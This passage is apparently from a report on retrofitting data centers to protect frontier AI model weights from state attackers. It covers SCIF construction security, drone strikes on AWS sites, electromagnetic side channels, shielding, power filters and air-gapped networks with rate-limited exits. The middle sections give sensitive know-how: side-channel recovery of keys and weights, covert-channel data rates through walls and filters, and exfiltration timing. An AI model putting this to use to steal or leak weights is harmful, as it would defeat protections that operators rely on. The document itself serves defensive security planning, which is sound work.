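The easiest rule to miss is that the construction site itself must be secured. A worker left alone with an open wall for an hour can hide a microphone, a transmitter or an undocumented conduit inside it, and the plasterboard then conceals the work from everyone who comes later. The specifications call the measures against this "construction security" and state, "Security begins when the initial requirement for a SCIF is known."

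Before anyone awards a construction contract, a site security manager must write a construction security plan and the accrediting official must approve it. The plan covers who may handle the drawings, who may enter the site and how guards check them. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, likewise tells its staff that the secure-room criteria affect planning and requests for proposals as well as design and construction. An ordinary data center has no such plan because nobody expected it to need one.

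Inside the United States, the requirements for workers are fairly light. American companies should do the work, using US citizens, permanent residents or certain other legal residents, and the official must arrange safeguards if anyone else takes part. Workers don't automatically need security clearances, and searches and vehicle checks are options to consider.

The chapters on facilities abroad set out the same government's rules for sites where it expects a hostile intelligence service to reach the workforce. Only Americans with a Secret clearance may close up walls, fit plasterboard or paint, and in countries with a higher technical threat they need Top Secret. Specially trained technicians watch the uncleared workers, including when they fill in utility trenches. Cleared staff may pick up to 35 percent of building materials at random from general stock, or 25 percent where the threat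 is higher, and may exceed that share only with materials they can inspect individually. Materials they can't inspect must travel under escort or in tamper-evident containers, and then stay in a locked store.

A data hall in Texas comes under the lighter domestic rules. But the kind of attacker that SL5 assumes could place someone with an American contractor, so the overseas chapters look like the better model for SL5. The facility chapter of the SL5 draft doesn't mention construction security, although the "applicable subset" of ICD 705 could include it.

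The overseas chapters also contain something close to an official retrofit procedure. When a secure area expands into ordinary space, the builders must carry out "maximum demolition" there, in effect stripping it back to the structure. Uncleared workers may do the stripping under observation. Cleared workers then rebuild, and a government team searches the result for hidden devices. So the US government does convert ordinary rooms in difficult places instead of insisting on a new building. In a data hall, the procedure would be very disruptive because the racks, pipes and cable trays would all have to come out first. It would also leave the frame and foundations unchanged.

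A new campus avoids this problem only if the security plan comes before the first contract. If nobody vetted or watched the construction workers, a new building has the same gap in its history as an old one.

### What an inspection can establish

Inspectors of a finished building can confirm that the walls reach the structural ceiling, open a sample section to see what is inside, trace cables, and look at duct bars through the hatches. They can test sound insulation by playing loud speech six feet from a wall and listening on the other side. The accrediting official inspects before accreditation and then at least every five years, and the site's security officer inspects every year. These inspections establish whether the enclosure is built as required and whether the alarms work.

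Inspecting an existing data hall can't establish that nobody hid anything in it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center effectively concedes this in its rules on materials. For items that can't be inspected on site, the chapters on overseas construction rely on an unbroken record of custody from purchase to installation. If an escort loses sight of a shipment on the way, the builders must treat it as compromised and leave it out. The owner of an existing data hall has no such record for its concrete, cable or plasterboard.

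Specialist sweeps for hidden devices reduce the doubt about an existing hall, but a sweep that finds nothing is weaker evidence than having watched the walls being built. In an accredited SCIF, only teams established or sponsored by the US government may carry out these sweeps. A company that accredits its own hall is not automatically entitled to use those teams and would probably have to hire a private firm, whose quality it may struggle to judge. A sweep would also work better in an empty hall, because thousands of running machines give off electrical noise that could mask a small transmitter.

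The risk from a hidden device depends on what it could reach. A microphone in the wall of a data hall picks up mostly fan noise. A device that captures leaked signals or taps a cable could be far more serious, although encryption limits the value of a tapped cable. Offices where researchers talk are probably a better target for a microphone, so a company could reasonably strip and rebuild those before the data hall.

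### Attack from the air

Neither ICD 705's construction rules nor the SL5 draft's facility chapter covers attack from above. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported damage to two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain.

The sites were still offline in mid-September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). On September 15 AWS announced that it could not restore some of what it had lost. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centers with separate power and networks. According to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), damage across several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline,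 and data in one of the three UAE zones was beyond recovery. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) confirmed permanent losses for customers in both countries. Other customers had to move their work to different regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

These were commercial cloud sites within range of a state at war, so the attacks on them are weak evidence of the odds of an attack on a campus in Texas. They show that drones can put a large operator's data centers out of action for at least six months, even when the operator has ample money and spare capacity elsewhere. Spreading equipment across separate zones gives limited protection. It contained the permanent loss in the UAE, but in Bahrain the damage reached several zones at once.

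The most useful protection for an existing site may be a copy of its data somewhere else. AWS's statement concerned data "hosted exclusively" in the affected zone, so customers who also kept their data in another region still had it. Copying model weights helps them survive an attack but increases the risk of theft, because each copy could be stolen. The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to sit in a single facility, so a backup that can run the model needs a second, equally well-protected facility. An encrypted copy in a vault, with the key stored elsewhere, would be cheaper and would preserve the model, but not the ability to run it.

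An owner can probably screen generators and transformers, spread out new cooling units and store spare parts while the hall keeps running. Protecting the building itself is harder, since the roof can be thickened only as far as the frame can carry the weight. Shooting down drones is in practice a job for governments, and an owner can't move an existing site out of range. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering underground data centers. Those would have to be new, and their chillers or cooling towers would still be exposed at the surface.

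### What the standards leave open

A hall that passed every item above would be a good SCIF, but it would not necessarily be secure against the attackers that SL5 assumes. ICD 705's specifications were plainly written for offices. They cover safes, copiers, telephones, computer screens that face the door and conversations that carry through a wall. They allow for a SCIF that fills an entire building, but they contain nothing about racks that draw 100 kilowatts or coolant loops that run outdoors. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers. No data hall has been built to their adaptation, so nobody knows which rules would prove unworkable in a hall full of hardware.

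NIST's July draft, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), covers only the computing environment: how people get access to the machines, manage them and store data on them. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a "correlative initiative". An owner who wants official American guidance on the walls of an AI data center still has only the SCIF rules to borrow from.

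The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in its February 2026 gap analysis. It found that physical attacks matter more when the attacker is a capable state, yet outside classified settings, data center standards rarely recommend enough control of leaked signals. Operators can either treat an AI site like any other data center or improvise their own rules. The foundation suggested starting from NIST's catalog of controls and adding to it, as the SL5 draft did a month later. But the analysis assumes that one company owns and occupies the whole data center, and the hardest questions about neighbors' pipes and landlords' guards arise only in rented and shared buildings.

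The SL5 draft also leaves undecided whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, its own room or its own building. The choice would affect retrofits more than any detail of wall construction. If a locked and shielded rack is enough, the hall around it becomes a second line of defense, and the owner might be able to keep the existing ceiling. A requirement for a separate building would rule out most rented halls, however their walls are built.

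## Electromagnetic shielding: what measurements show can be added later

Whether shielded racks would be enough depends on how much information leaks from the machines through stray signals and how well metal blocks those signals. Public measurements and basic physics support a narrower claim about retrofits than the one Harris and Harris made. Contractors can build a very effective metal room inside an existing building, but an AI cluster needs far more power and cooling than the rooms they usually build, and every pipe and cable entering the room is a possible leak.

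### Why running chips leak

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors, and each switch moves a little electric charge. Changing currents produce electromagnetic waves, so the chip and its wiring act as small, unintended antennas. Regulators limit these emissions because they can interfere with radios, and manufacturers try to reduce them, but *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2019) notes that nobody can avoid them entirely.

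The emissions carry information because the current depends on the data. Overwriting one stored number with another takes more power when more bits change. The difference is tiny and mostly hidden in noise, but an eavesdropper who records the same operation many times and knows the input data can test which secret value best fits the recordings. Researchers call an unintended source of information like this a side channel.

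The electricity supply shows the same variations, even at the scale of a whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modeled a meter that reads a facility's power 20 times a second. Training produced a regular rhythm in the readings, and inference did not. The study aimed to help inspectors find undeclared training runs, but a spy with access to the substation could also tell when training was under way. That would help someone time sabotage, but the spy would learn nothing about the weights.

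### Keys, architecture and weights

Encryption keys are the easiest target. They are short, and good ciphers mix them thoroughly with the data, so a wrong guess soon stops fitting the recordings. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an eavesdropper with noise-free recordings, who needed fewer than ten of them to recover a full key for AES, the most common cipher. Real recordings are noisy, so a real attack would need more. The key is also useless without a copy of the encrypted weights. IAPS considers today's AI hardware poorly defended against this kind of attack, and says that secret chip designs make it hard for independent researchers to check.

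A model's architecture is also fairly exposed. A chip works through a model layer by layer, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the boundaries between layers can be visible in a simple plot of the chip's power draw. Harris and Harris watched a live demonstration in which an attacker reconstructed the architecture of a small model from power consumption alone. However, many of the successful published attacks come from software running on the same machine as the target, a risk in shared clouds that no metal enclosure would stop.

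Weights are much harder to recover. In the strongest recent experiment on real hardware, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (*Kraken*, 2026) placed a probe at the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network from at most a few hundred thousand recordings, where earlier work had needed millions. They controlled the inputs to make the task easier.

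Horvath and colleagues also measured from farther away, with an antenna behind glass one meter from an RTX 4090, a gaming card, running a language model with about a billion weights. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighboring weights and tried to find the eighth, in three different parts of the model. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Leakage was detectable at one meter, but the researchers say that exploiting it is not yet practical.

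Qaiss and colleagues studied how many recordings it would take to copy a complete, trained model. Even with noise-free recordings, the number grew exponentially with the number of layers. They needed 5,000 recordings to copy an eight-layer image classifier well enough to match its accuracy, and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For a 21-layer model, 200,000 weren't enough, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. They then added noise at a level estimated from an earlier physical experiment. With more than 12 million recordings of another image classifier, they recovered about a third of the weights in the first layer exactly and less than 2 percent of those in the second.

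A spy may also settle for a model's prompts and outputs. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) used electromagnetic leakage to recover both from language models running on small devices. At a company whose models do research, that text would include research ideas. The SL5 draft treats outputs as critical assets because a rival could use them to train an imitation.

None of these experiments used a data center accelerator or took place in a hall where thousands of chips run at once. Emissions from the other machines would probably mask much of the signal from any one chip, but a state agency would have better antennas than a university laboratory and could spend longer collecting signals.

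### Could a leak carry a whole model?

The usual argument against this is that leaked signals are too faint and slow to carry terabytes. Harris and Harris disagree, writing that these technologies "may be far more advanced than is widely recognized". They consider it plausible that some hostile states can extract weights directly "under certain conditions". The lines between these two statements are redacted and presumably explain why. The only indication they felt able to share was the demonstration described above, which recovered a model's architecture but not its weights.

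The public evidence favors the skeptics. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, concluded on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of a large language model. In the published attacks, the eavesdropper also knows the model's inputs, which would be difficult to learn if the model were used only inside a sealed network. During training, the weights change at every step, so repeated recordings don't measure the same numbers.

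Still, the bandwidth argument has two weak points. First, an attacker may not need an exact copy. Qaiss and colleagues found that a thief who had recovered just the first few layers needed much less data to train a working imitation of the rest. Second, many companies adapt a public model by changing a small share of its weights, and a thief would only have to recover those. A frontier developer that trains its own models from scratch is better protected against this second problem.

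The more serious weakness is that a compromised machine can be made to transmit data deliberately. MIRI cites a 2020 experiment, BitJabber, in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. At that rate, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would leak in about 65 days, and one with a trillion in two and a half years. An attacker would first have to install malicious software on the machine and place a receiver close to the wall. Even a standard metal desktop case cut the range to about three meters, compared with more than eight for a case with a glass panel.

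An owner worried only about passive eavesdropping could reasonably put most of the effort into protecting cryptographic keys, but one who expects tampered hardware or software also needs metal shielding.

### What a metal wall does

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB of shielding cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten, so 30 dB leaves a thousandth of it and 100 dB leaves one ten-billionth.

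When a radio wave hits metal, it drives currents in the surface that reflect most of the wave and turn the rest into heat. At 800 megahertz, the part that enters mild steel loses about 9 dB every seven micrometers, according to MIRI. A one-millimeter sheet is about 140 times that thick, so in theory it provides more than 1,200 dB of shielding. Real rooms fall far short of this because signals escape through gaps rather than through the steel. The raw steel is also cheap, at $310 to $445 for an enclosure around eight racks by MIRI's estimate.

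Slowly changing magnetic fields are the exception. Fields penetrate ten times deeper into metal when their frequency falls by a factor of 100, so thin sheets block little at the lowest frequencies. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 RF Shielded Enclosures* (2012), a manufacturer's datasheet, rates a modular steel room at 100 dB of magnetic field attenuation at 200 kilohertz, 56 dB at 10 kilohertz and 20 dB at 1 kilohertz.

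Low-frequency signals carry little data, which limits how much can leak. In one experiment that MIRI describes, software varied a processor's workload to send 40 bits per second through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 meters away. At that rate, leaking the 70-billion-weight model would take more than 400 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take less than seven seconds. These fields also drop to about an eighth of their strength when the distance doubles, so a few meters of guarded space outside the metal is a good defense.

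### Pipes, vents and seams

A tube through a metal wall lets radio waves pass only if it is wide enough for their wavelength. The lowest frequency that gets through is called the cutoff. For a round, air-filled tube:

cutoff in gigahertz ≈ 17.6 ÷ diameter in centimeters

Well below a tube's cutoff frequency, a wave loses about 32 dB for each tube diameter it travels, so a tube a little over three times as long as it is wide provides 100 dB of attenuation.

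A cooling pipe 10 centimeters across has a cutoff frequency near 1.8 gigahertz. If it held only air, a 200-megahertz signal would lose 100 dB in about 32 centimeters, but a signal at 2.5 gigahertz, a typical clock speed for a modern GPU, would travel through it almost freely.

Radio waves are about nine times shorter in water than in air, so filling the same pipe with water lowers its cutoff to around 200 megahertz and lets in signals that the empty pipe would have blocked. Water also absorbs radio energy, strongly above about a gigahertz and much less at a few hundred megahertz. A long pipe will weaken the highest frequencies considerably, but the designer should measure the result and not trust the formula for air. Keeping a water-filled tube below its cutoff up to 10 gigahertz would require a bore of about two millimeters, which is far too narrow for a main coolant line.

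The water can also carry electrical signals directly, as can a metal pipe. MIRI suggests grounding both to the enclosure. It also suggests letting the coolant fall through open air in a transparent tank inside the enclosure, which breaks the column of water and makes hidden cables easy to see. No one has built this for an AI rack, and a contractor would have to drain each cooling loop to add it to a running hall.

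An installer can shield an air vent by filling it with metal honeycomb, which still lets air through because the cell walls are thin. An open vent 60 centimeters wide has a cutoff of about 0.3 gigahertz and leaks nearly everything above that, while a honeycomb cell three millimeters across has a cutoff near 59 gigahertz. By the simple formula, cells of that width provide 100 dB of shielding at 10 gigahertz if they are just one centimeter deep, although real panels need to be deeper because thousands of cells leak together. The steel bars that ICD 705 requires in large ducts are much too far apart to provide this shielding.

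Leakage through seams and doors depends on the length of the gap, even when the gap is very narrow. A slit 15 centimeters long lets out a one-gigahertz signal very well, so one worn strip along a door can ruin the shielding of an otherwise excellent room. Screws cause similar problems. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, warns that the rods holding up pipes and ducts can make hundreds or thousands of holes in a shielded ceiling, often drilled by contractors who have never worked with shielding.

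Data cables are easy to run through a shield if they are optical. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so fiber doesn't need a filter where it crosses the shield. USACE's *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), a US military guide specification, confirms that it can cross through a narrow metal tube without one. AI clusters already use fiber for most links between racks.

### Power lines

Power cables have to be copper or aluminum, and a wire that runs through a shield picks up signals on one side and radiates them on the other. Each conductor therefore needs a filter where it crosses the shield, to let the low-frequency mains current through and block higher-frequency signals.

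NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106, requires 100 dB of isolation on power lines from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Before the test, the power-line filters must run at full load for ten hours, and their cases may not get more than 25 degrees Celsius hotter than the room.

Each filter can carry only so much current, so the number of filters grows with the load. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). On a 415-volt three-phase supply, a 200-kilowatt rack draws about 280 amperes through each of three conductors. A 30-megawatt cluster, the size of the training run estimated earlier, needs about 42,000 amperes per phase. If each filter handles 400 amperes, the cluster needs about 315 filters across the three phases, plus more for any neutral conductors. An owner who bought filters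 for 100-kilowatt racks would need roughly twice the capacity for the same number of Vera Rubin racks.

The number of power cables that need filters also depends on where the shield is placed. MIRI counts 64 power cables for a group of eight racks, so shielding 200 racks in groups of eight would mean filtering 1,600 cables. A shield around the whole room can cross the power supply farther upstream, where fewer, thicker conductors carry the same current. Filters are probably the main cost of MIRI's design, partly because manufacturers still make them to order and largely by hand.

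Filters, like walls, block low frequencies poorly. MIRI notes that commercial models often let signals of several kilohertz through, which would fall short of the NSA's figure. A hidden transmitter could use those frequencies to send roughly 10,000 bits per second over each cable. Filters that pass mains power also cannot hide the slow swings in a training site's power draw, which can fall from nearly full load to 20 or 25 percent within seconds and recover just as fast. Batteries inside the protected area could smooth out these swings, but at tens of megawatts, installing them would be a large project in itself.

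If an existing hall has two independent power feeds that can each carry the full load, an electrician can fit filters to one feed while the other keeps the racks running. Otherwise, fitting the filters requires an outage.

### Rack, room, building or distance

The SL5 draft calls for radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning in every Red Zone. Systems in a weight enclave that handle protected models also need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, though Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether the racks must meet the full specification or a reduced one.

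A shielded rack has the smallest surface and is the easiest to add, since a technician can shut down and replace one rack at a time. But its small size makes the openings harder to shield. Two hundred kilowatts of power, the coolant to remove that much heat, and a large bundle of fiber all have to enter a box with a footprint of about half a square meter. For this reason, MIRI chose a weaker enclosure around eight racks, with metal on at least five sides, and added jamming and sensors to compensate.

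A shielded room divides the problem into more manageable pieces, but it needs metal on all six sides. In a running hall, the racks stand on the floor that needs covering, so the owner must empty the hall first. Testing is also a big job, because NSA 94-106 calls for at least one test location for every 180 square feet of surface. The 60-by-30-meter hall from the previous section has 4,680 square meters of walls, floor and ceiling, so it would need about 280 test locations, plus tests around every door, duct and filter. The room's official rating is the worst result measured at any location.

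Shielding a whole building means more surface, more doors and more traffic through them. USACE's guide covers welded floor shields with a concrete slab on top, which are simple to install before the walls go up, but adding one later would mean tearing out the floor. The guide doesn't cover the expansion joints that very large shields need because the metal expands and contracts with temperature. The panel of builders who called whole-building shielding impractical had good reason to worry about upkeep, although NSA 94-106 requires an enclosure to keep its performance for five years without anyone retightening the bolts.

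Distance is a weak substitute for shielding. In open air, a signal loses 20 dB each time the distance grows tenfold. Moving the fence from one meter to 100 meters therefore gains 40 dB, but matching a 100 dB shield would take 100 kilometers. Forty decibels is still useful. As a rough estimate, the one-meter experiment that used two million recordings would need about 20 billion at 100 meters with the same antenna. A larger antenna would reduce that number, and distance does not protect against signals that travel along a cable or pipe.

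| Measure | Running hall | Emptied hall | New building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded racks | One at a time, each with an outage | Yes | Yes |
| Five-sided enclosure around eight racks | Probably, one group at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Six-sided shielded room | No | Yes, if height and floor strength allow | Yes |
| Shield around the whole building | No | Only by rebuilding the floor | Yes |
| Power-line filters | Yes, with a spare feed | Yes | Yes |
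| More distance from outsiders | By buying land or removing outer racks | By buying land or leaving space inside | Yes, by choice of site |

### Is a retrofit impossible?

An ordinary room can clearly be shielded after it is built. NSA 94-106 assumes that a shielded enclosure will often go inside another room. It directs buyers to specify the dimensions and available power of the "parent room", and it allows enclosures that workers can take apart and reassemble. Crews normally bolt these enclosures together from the inside, so they don't need space to work behind them. That weakens the argument that a hall built without extra space around its racks can never be shielded, though classified rules may still require clearance between the equipment and the metal.

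*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article from In Compliance Magazine, describes modular systems that can be installed inside a building and provide 100 dB of shielding up to 10 gigahertz. Buyers also order such rooms to fit a given space. One tender on BidNet Direct, a procurement site, was for an enclosure with 100 dB of shielding at 10 gigahertz that had to fit within 13 by 17 feet. The tender included two power filters, while a 30-megawatt cluster needs hundreds.

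Measurements of finished rooms show how much shielding depends on the method of construction. In Part 2 of its guide, In Compliance Magazine compared a room built strictly to NSA 94-106 with one that used foil-lined ICD 705 walls. The second room also had shielded doors, filters and treated pipe openings, which is more than ICD 705 normally requires. Its shielding was still weaker by an average of at least 55 dB, a factor of about 300,000 in power, and by up to 80 dB at some points. The comparison is imperfect because the second room had windows, its owner had asked for only 10 to 30 dB, and the test frequencies differed slightly. The magazine doesn't report whether either room was a retrofit.

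This gap matters for the SL5 draft, which bases its Red Zones on ICD 705. A company could line its walls with foil and meet the construction rules, but get a far weaker shield than the one required for its racks. That may be good enough if the racks reach 100 dB. If they can't, the room has to provide most of the shielding and the owner has to empty the hall.

Doors pose a smaller problem with a known solution. In Compliance Magazine found no door on the market that meets both a SCIF's usual sound requirements and the radio requirements of NSA 94-106. Taking a high-security lock apart to fit it into a shielded door also voids the lock's security rating. Builders get around this by installing two doors with a vestibule between them, and the SL5 draft requires a vestibule anyway.

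The claim that owners can't retrofit shielding is therefore too strong in general, though it is close to right for a hall that has to stay in full operation and for a shield around an entire existing building. For an emptied hall, the main obstacles are the cost of lost computing time and the lack of experience at this scale. Small shielded rooms are evidence that the metal will work, but they provide little evidence of how hundreds of filters and large coolant lines would perform together. A new building would face the same untested combination, but its designers could keep the openings few and give them enough space.

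### What outsiders can't check

The NSA released 94-106 after a freedom of information request, so any company can hire a laboratory to test whether its room reaches 100 dB. It is harder for the company to find out whether 100 dB is more than it needs or too little. That depends on how strongly the equipment radiates, how close an attacker can get and how good the attacker's receivers are. The US government classifies many of its TEMPEST standards on these points, and MIRI reports that vendors test some filters against classified specifications.

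On US government projects, a certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the threat and decides how much shielding a room needs. A company that accredits its own hall doesn't automatically have access to such a specialist. Thiergart and colleagues list the TEMPEST classification of Red Zones as an open question. Until someone with the right clearance answers it, an owner can't know whether to buy better racks, line the room with shielding, or start again on a larger site.

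## Separating networks, staff, power and cooling: what design studies propose

A data hall can't be sealed completely, because its machines need electricity, coolant, data and repairs. In a commercial building, the hall usually shares several of these with the landlord or other tenants. Two groups have published designs for controlling such connections in a facility that has to withstand attacks by a major state. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard describes a network for a company that trains models and does research with them. RAND's design, from August 2026, covers only inference and is much stricter. Both focus on the computers and include little about pumps and generators, so the owner of an existing hall has to work out much of how to separate the utilities alone.

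### A sealed network with a slow exit

Thiergart and colleagues propose putting everything that handles protected models on one air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can include several data centers and offices if each follows the same physical rules, so a researcher in San Francisco could use it from a secure room there.

The weight enclaves sit inside this network and hold the systems that need the weights for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into how a model works internally. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and try out code there interactively. Experiments run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments that allow even unreviewed code.

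The model's answers and plans have to leave the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues propose sending them through an exit where hardware limits the data rate. Even an undetected attacker who controls the computers inside can't send data through that exit faster than the hardware allows. The method works because model weights are very large and most useful outputs are small.

The draft doesn't set a speed. For a 2-terabyte weight file and a link of one megabit per second, the sum is:

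2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 185 days

This assumes that the thief can use the whole link and that nobody notices for six months. A thief could cut the time to about 93 days by storing each weight at half the precision, which would make the stolen model somewhat worse. At 100 kilobits per second, the full file would take five years.

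The same link, at one megabit per second, could carry the legitimate output of some 600 copies of a model, each producing 50 tokens per second. A token is about four characters of text, or 32 bits, so the link carries around 31,000 tokens per second. A large facility would produce far more. If the 14,300 accelerators from the earlier 30-megawatt estimate each produced 1,000 tokens per second, a modest rate compared with the thousands that MIRI considers possible, their output would fill a link of 460 megabits per second. A link that fast could carry the 2-terabyte file out in less than ten hours.

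A company that chose the one-megabit link would have to keep more than 99 percent of this text inside, even if it compressed outgoing text to a quarter of its size. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before sending them out, or releasing only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. These measures might be enough, but nobody has shown that automated research works well under such a limit. The right link speed is one of the draft's open questions.

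As with leaked signals, limiting data transfer speed does not protect small secrets such as encryption keys. RAND's framework for protecting research methods lists 44 attack vectors, and a limit meant to prevent the theft of terabytes would not stop any that move only a page of text.

The limiter is small enough to fit in any hall, and Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate-limited gateways as an option for high-security AI data centers. In an existing cluster, installing the limiter is easier than finding every other cable that leaves the enclave, including those for storage, monitoring and repairs.

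### Links between sites

Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the slow exit has to travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions conflict with how some companies now train models. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can work on the same training run almost in real time. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their restrictions may make such training infeasible. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, they offer one speculative alternative. The sites would train separately and exchange updates on physical drives once a day.

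This may be the most important rule in the draft for choosing between old and new buildings. It prevents a developer from joining several small retrofitted halls in different cities into one large enclave. That hardly matters at 30 megawatts, because one hall or building may be big enough, but at 450 megawatts the rule excludes nearly every building not already on a very large campus. The draft is unclear about whether neighboring buildings on one campus count as a single facility.

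The rest of the protected network can span several sites over encrypted links. At each site boundary, traffic must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to get past the other. The National Security Agency calls this the "Rule of Two". Both devices need at least Level 3 certification under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption equipment. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone also need hardened conduit and alarms, although SCIF rules normally require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

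The encryptors take up little rack space, but laying the conduit may require digging across someone else's land. Two devices in series also fail more often than one. If each is unavailable for nine hours a year, the link is down for about 18. The draft doesn't yet specify how to provide backups that fail safely. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even this arrangement can protect a long-distance link from a major state.

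### Two people at a time

The draft applies the same idea of compartmentation to staff. Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also require two people, which a company can enforce by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither part works alone.

The two-person rule requires a lot of staff but no construction. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so two posts take about ten, not counting repair technicians. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Every technician who replaces a part needs the top clearance or an escort who has it. In a rented hall, the provider's technicians normally do this work for many customers, so the developer would have to get some of them cleared, escort them, or bring in its own.

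### RAND's stripped-down facility

A facility could avoid many of these visits if it had fewer functions and could wait longer for repairs. RAND's August design for secure inference data centers takes roughly this approach. A research cluster needs flexible software and frequent access, but a facility that only runs a finished model can operate with much less of both.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from a March 2026 workshop, describes a design method that RAND's proposal is probably based on, since one of the two authors works at RAND. The method adapts STPA, a technique from accident prevention. Engineers using STPA first identify the losses they must prevent, such as the theft of a model. They then describe the facility as a set of controllers, human or automatic, and look for commands that could lead to a loss. Comer and Young listed the steps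 needed to run a model, removed every step and feature they could, defined what each remaining controller may do, and repeated the process.

They settled five trade-offs, listed here with their likely cost to an operator:

| Topic | Decision | Likely cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerate delays and interruptions | Users can't count on an immediate answer |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Every new model or bug fix needs a controlled update |
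| Design | Custom-built for one purpose | Less use of ordinary commercial software |
| Deliveries | Restrict what comes in | Staff must plan spare parts well ahead |
| People | Minimal presence on site | Broken machines wait for repair |

RAND proposes dividing the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes. An optical diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and a light detector at the other, with no fiber going back, so a software flaw can't make the detector transmit. But the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat messages or add extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

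A facility that answers users' questions needs two data diodes, which are one-way links, with one for incoming traffic and one for outgoing. Separating the two directions makes it much harder for an intruder to carry on the back-and-forth exchange that most network break-ins rely on. But stolen weights can still leave through the outgoing link, and a diode doesn't limit how fast. That link therefore also needs a speed limit, or a device that checks every outgoing message against a strict format.

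RAND wants formal verification for the rules the parts use to communicate. This means proving mathematically that a program or circuit follows its specification in every possible case. This is easiest for small, simple components, which is one reason to remove features first. But a proof covers only what the specification covers, so it wouldn't reveal a hidden transmitter or a signal leaking through a power cable.

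Comer and Young concluded that adding safeguards to an ordinary data center, the "general purpose + controls" approach, has "limited upside". This is thin evidence for constructing a new building, because it is one line on a slide about lessons from a design exercise, with no test or cost comparison. The conclusion also seems to be mainly about the computers and how people run them. A developer could install a special-purpose system with fixed software in an existing hall if it also controlled the hall's connections. The finding therefore supports replacing a commercial cloud's software and remote administration more than it supports replacing the building.

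The RAND design isn't suitable for training because researchers change the code constantly. But a developer could use something close to it for the part of an SL5 network that runs finished models, and keep the looser rules for the parts used for experiments. Nobody has published an account of a full-scale build of either design.

### Other tenants and technicians

A commercial hall starts with many more connections than either design allows. Distinguishing attackers who use force from spies helps in deciding which to cut first. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), from Britain's protective security agency, NPSA, advises owners to deter, detect and delay attackers who use force. Against spies, it recommends placing barriers, access controls and detection as close as possible to whatever needs protection. The second approach suits a retrofit, because a tenant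 can usually change the room around its racks more easily than the fence.

Other tenants can threaten both secrecy and operation. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a customer on shared hardware may find remnants of another customer's data in an accelerator's memory, or misuse power and heat to disturb that customer's work. A cloud provider can prevent this with software settings that reserve whole machines for one customer, but strangers can still walk close to the developer's racks. NPSA's *The data hall* suggests cages, locks that record each use, and tamper-evident seals. These are useful at lower security levels, but a Red Zone needs a complete enclosure, so a developer aiming for SL5 would have to lease a whole hall or wall off its own part.

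When two wires run side by side, a signal in one can also appear faintly in the other, which engineers call crosstalk. NPSA points out that cameras and door controls add more cables and so more chances for crosstalk. A contractor installing security equipment should therefore keep its wiring away from the protected network. Optical fiber avoids the problem.

Building maintenance technicians put data and equipment at risk if they have to work in the data hall. NPSA suggests keeping building equipment outside the hall. That is difficult in many liquid-cooled halls, where the cabinets that pump coolant to the racks stand at the ends of the rows. Moving the cabinets requires space in the next room or corridor, new pipes and an outage for each row. If there is no space, the developer can have its own security-cleared staff maintain the cabinets.

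### Server management controllers

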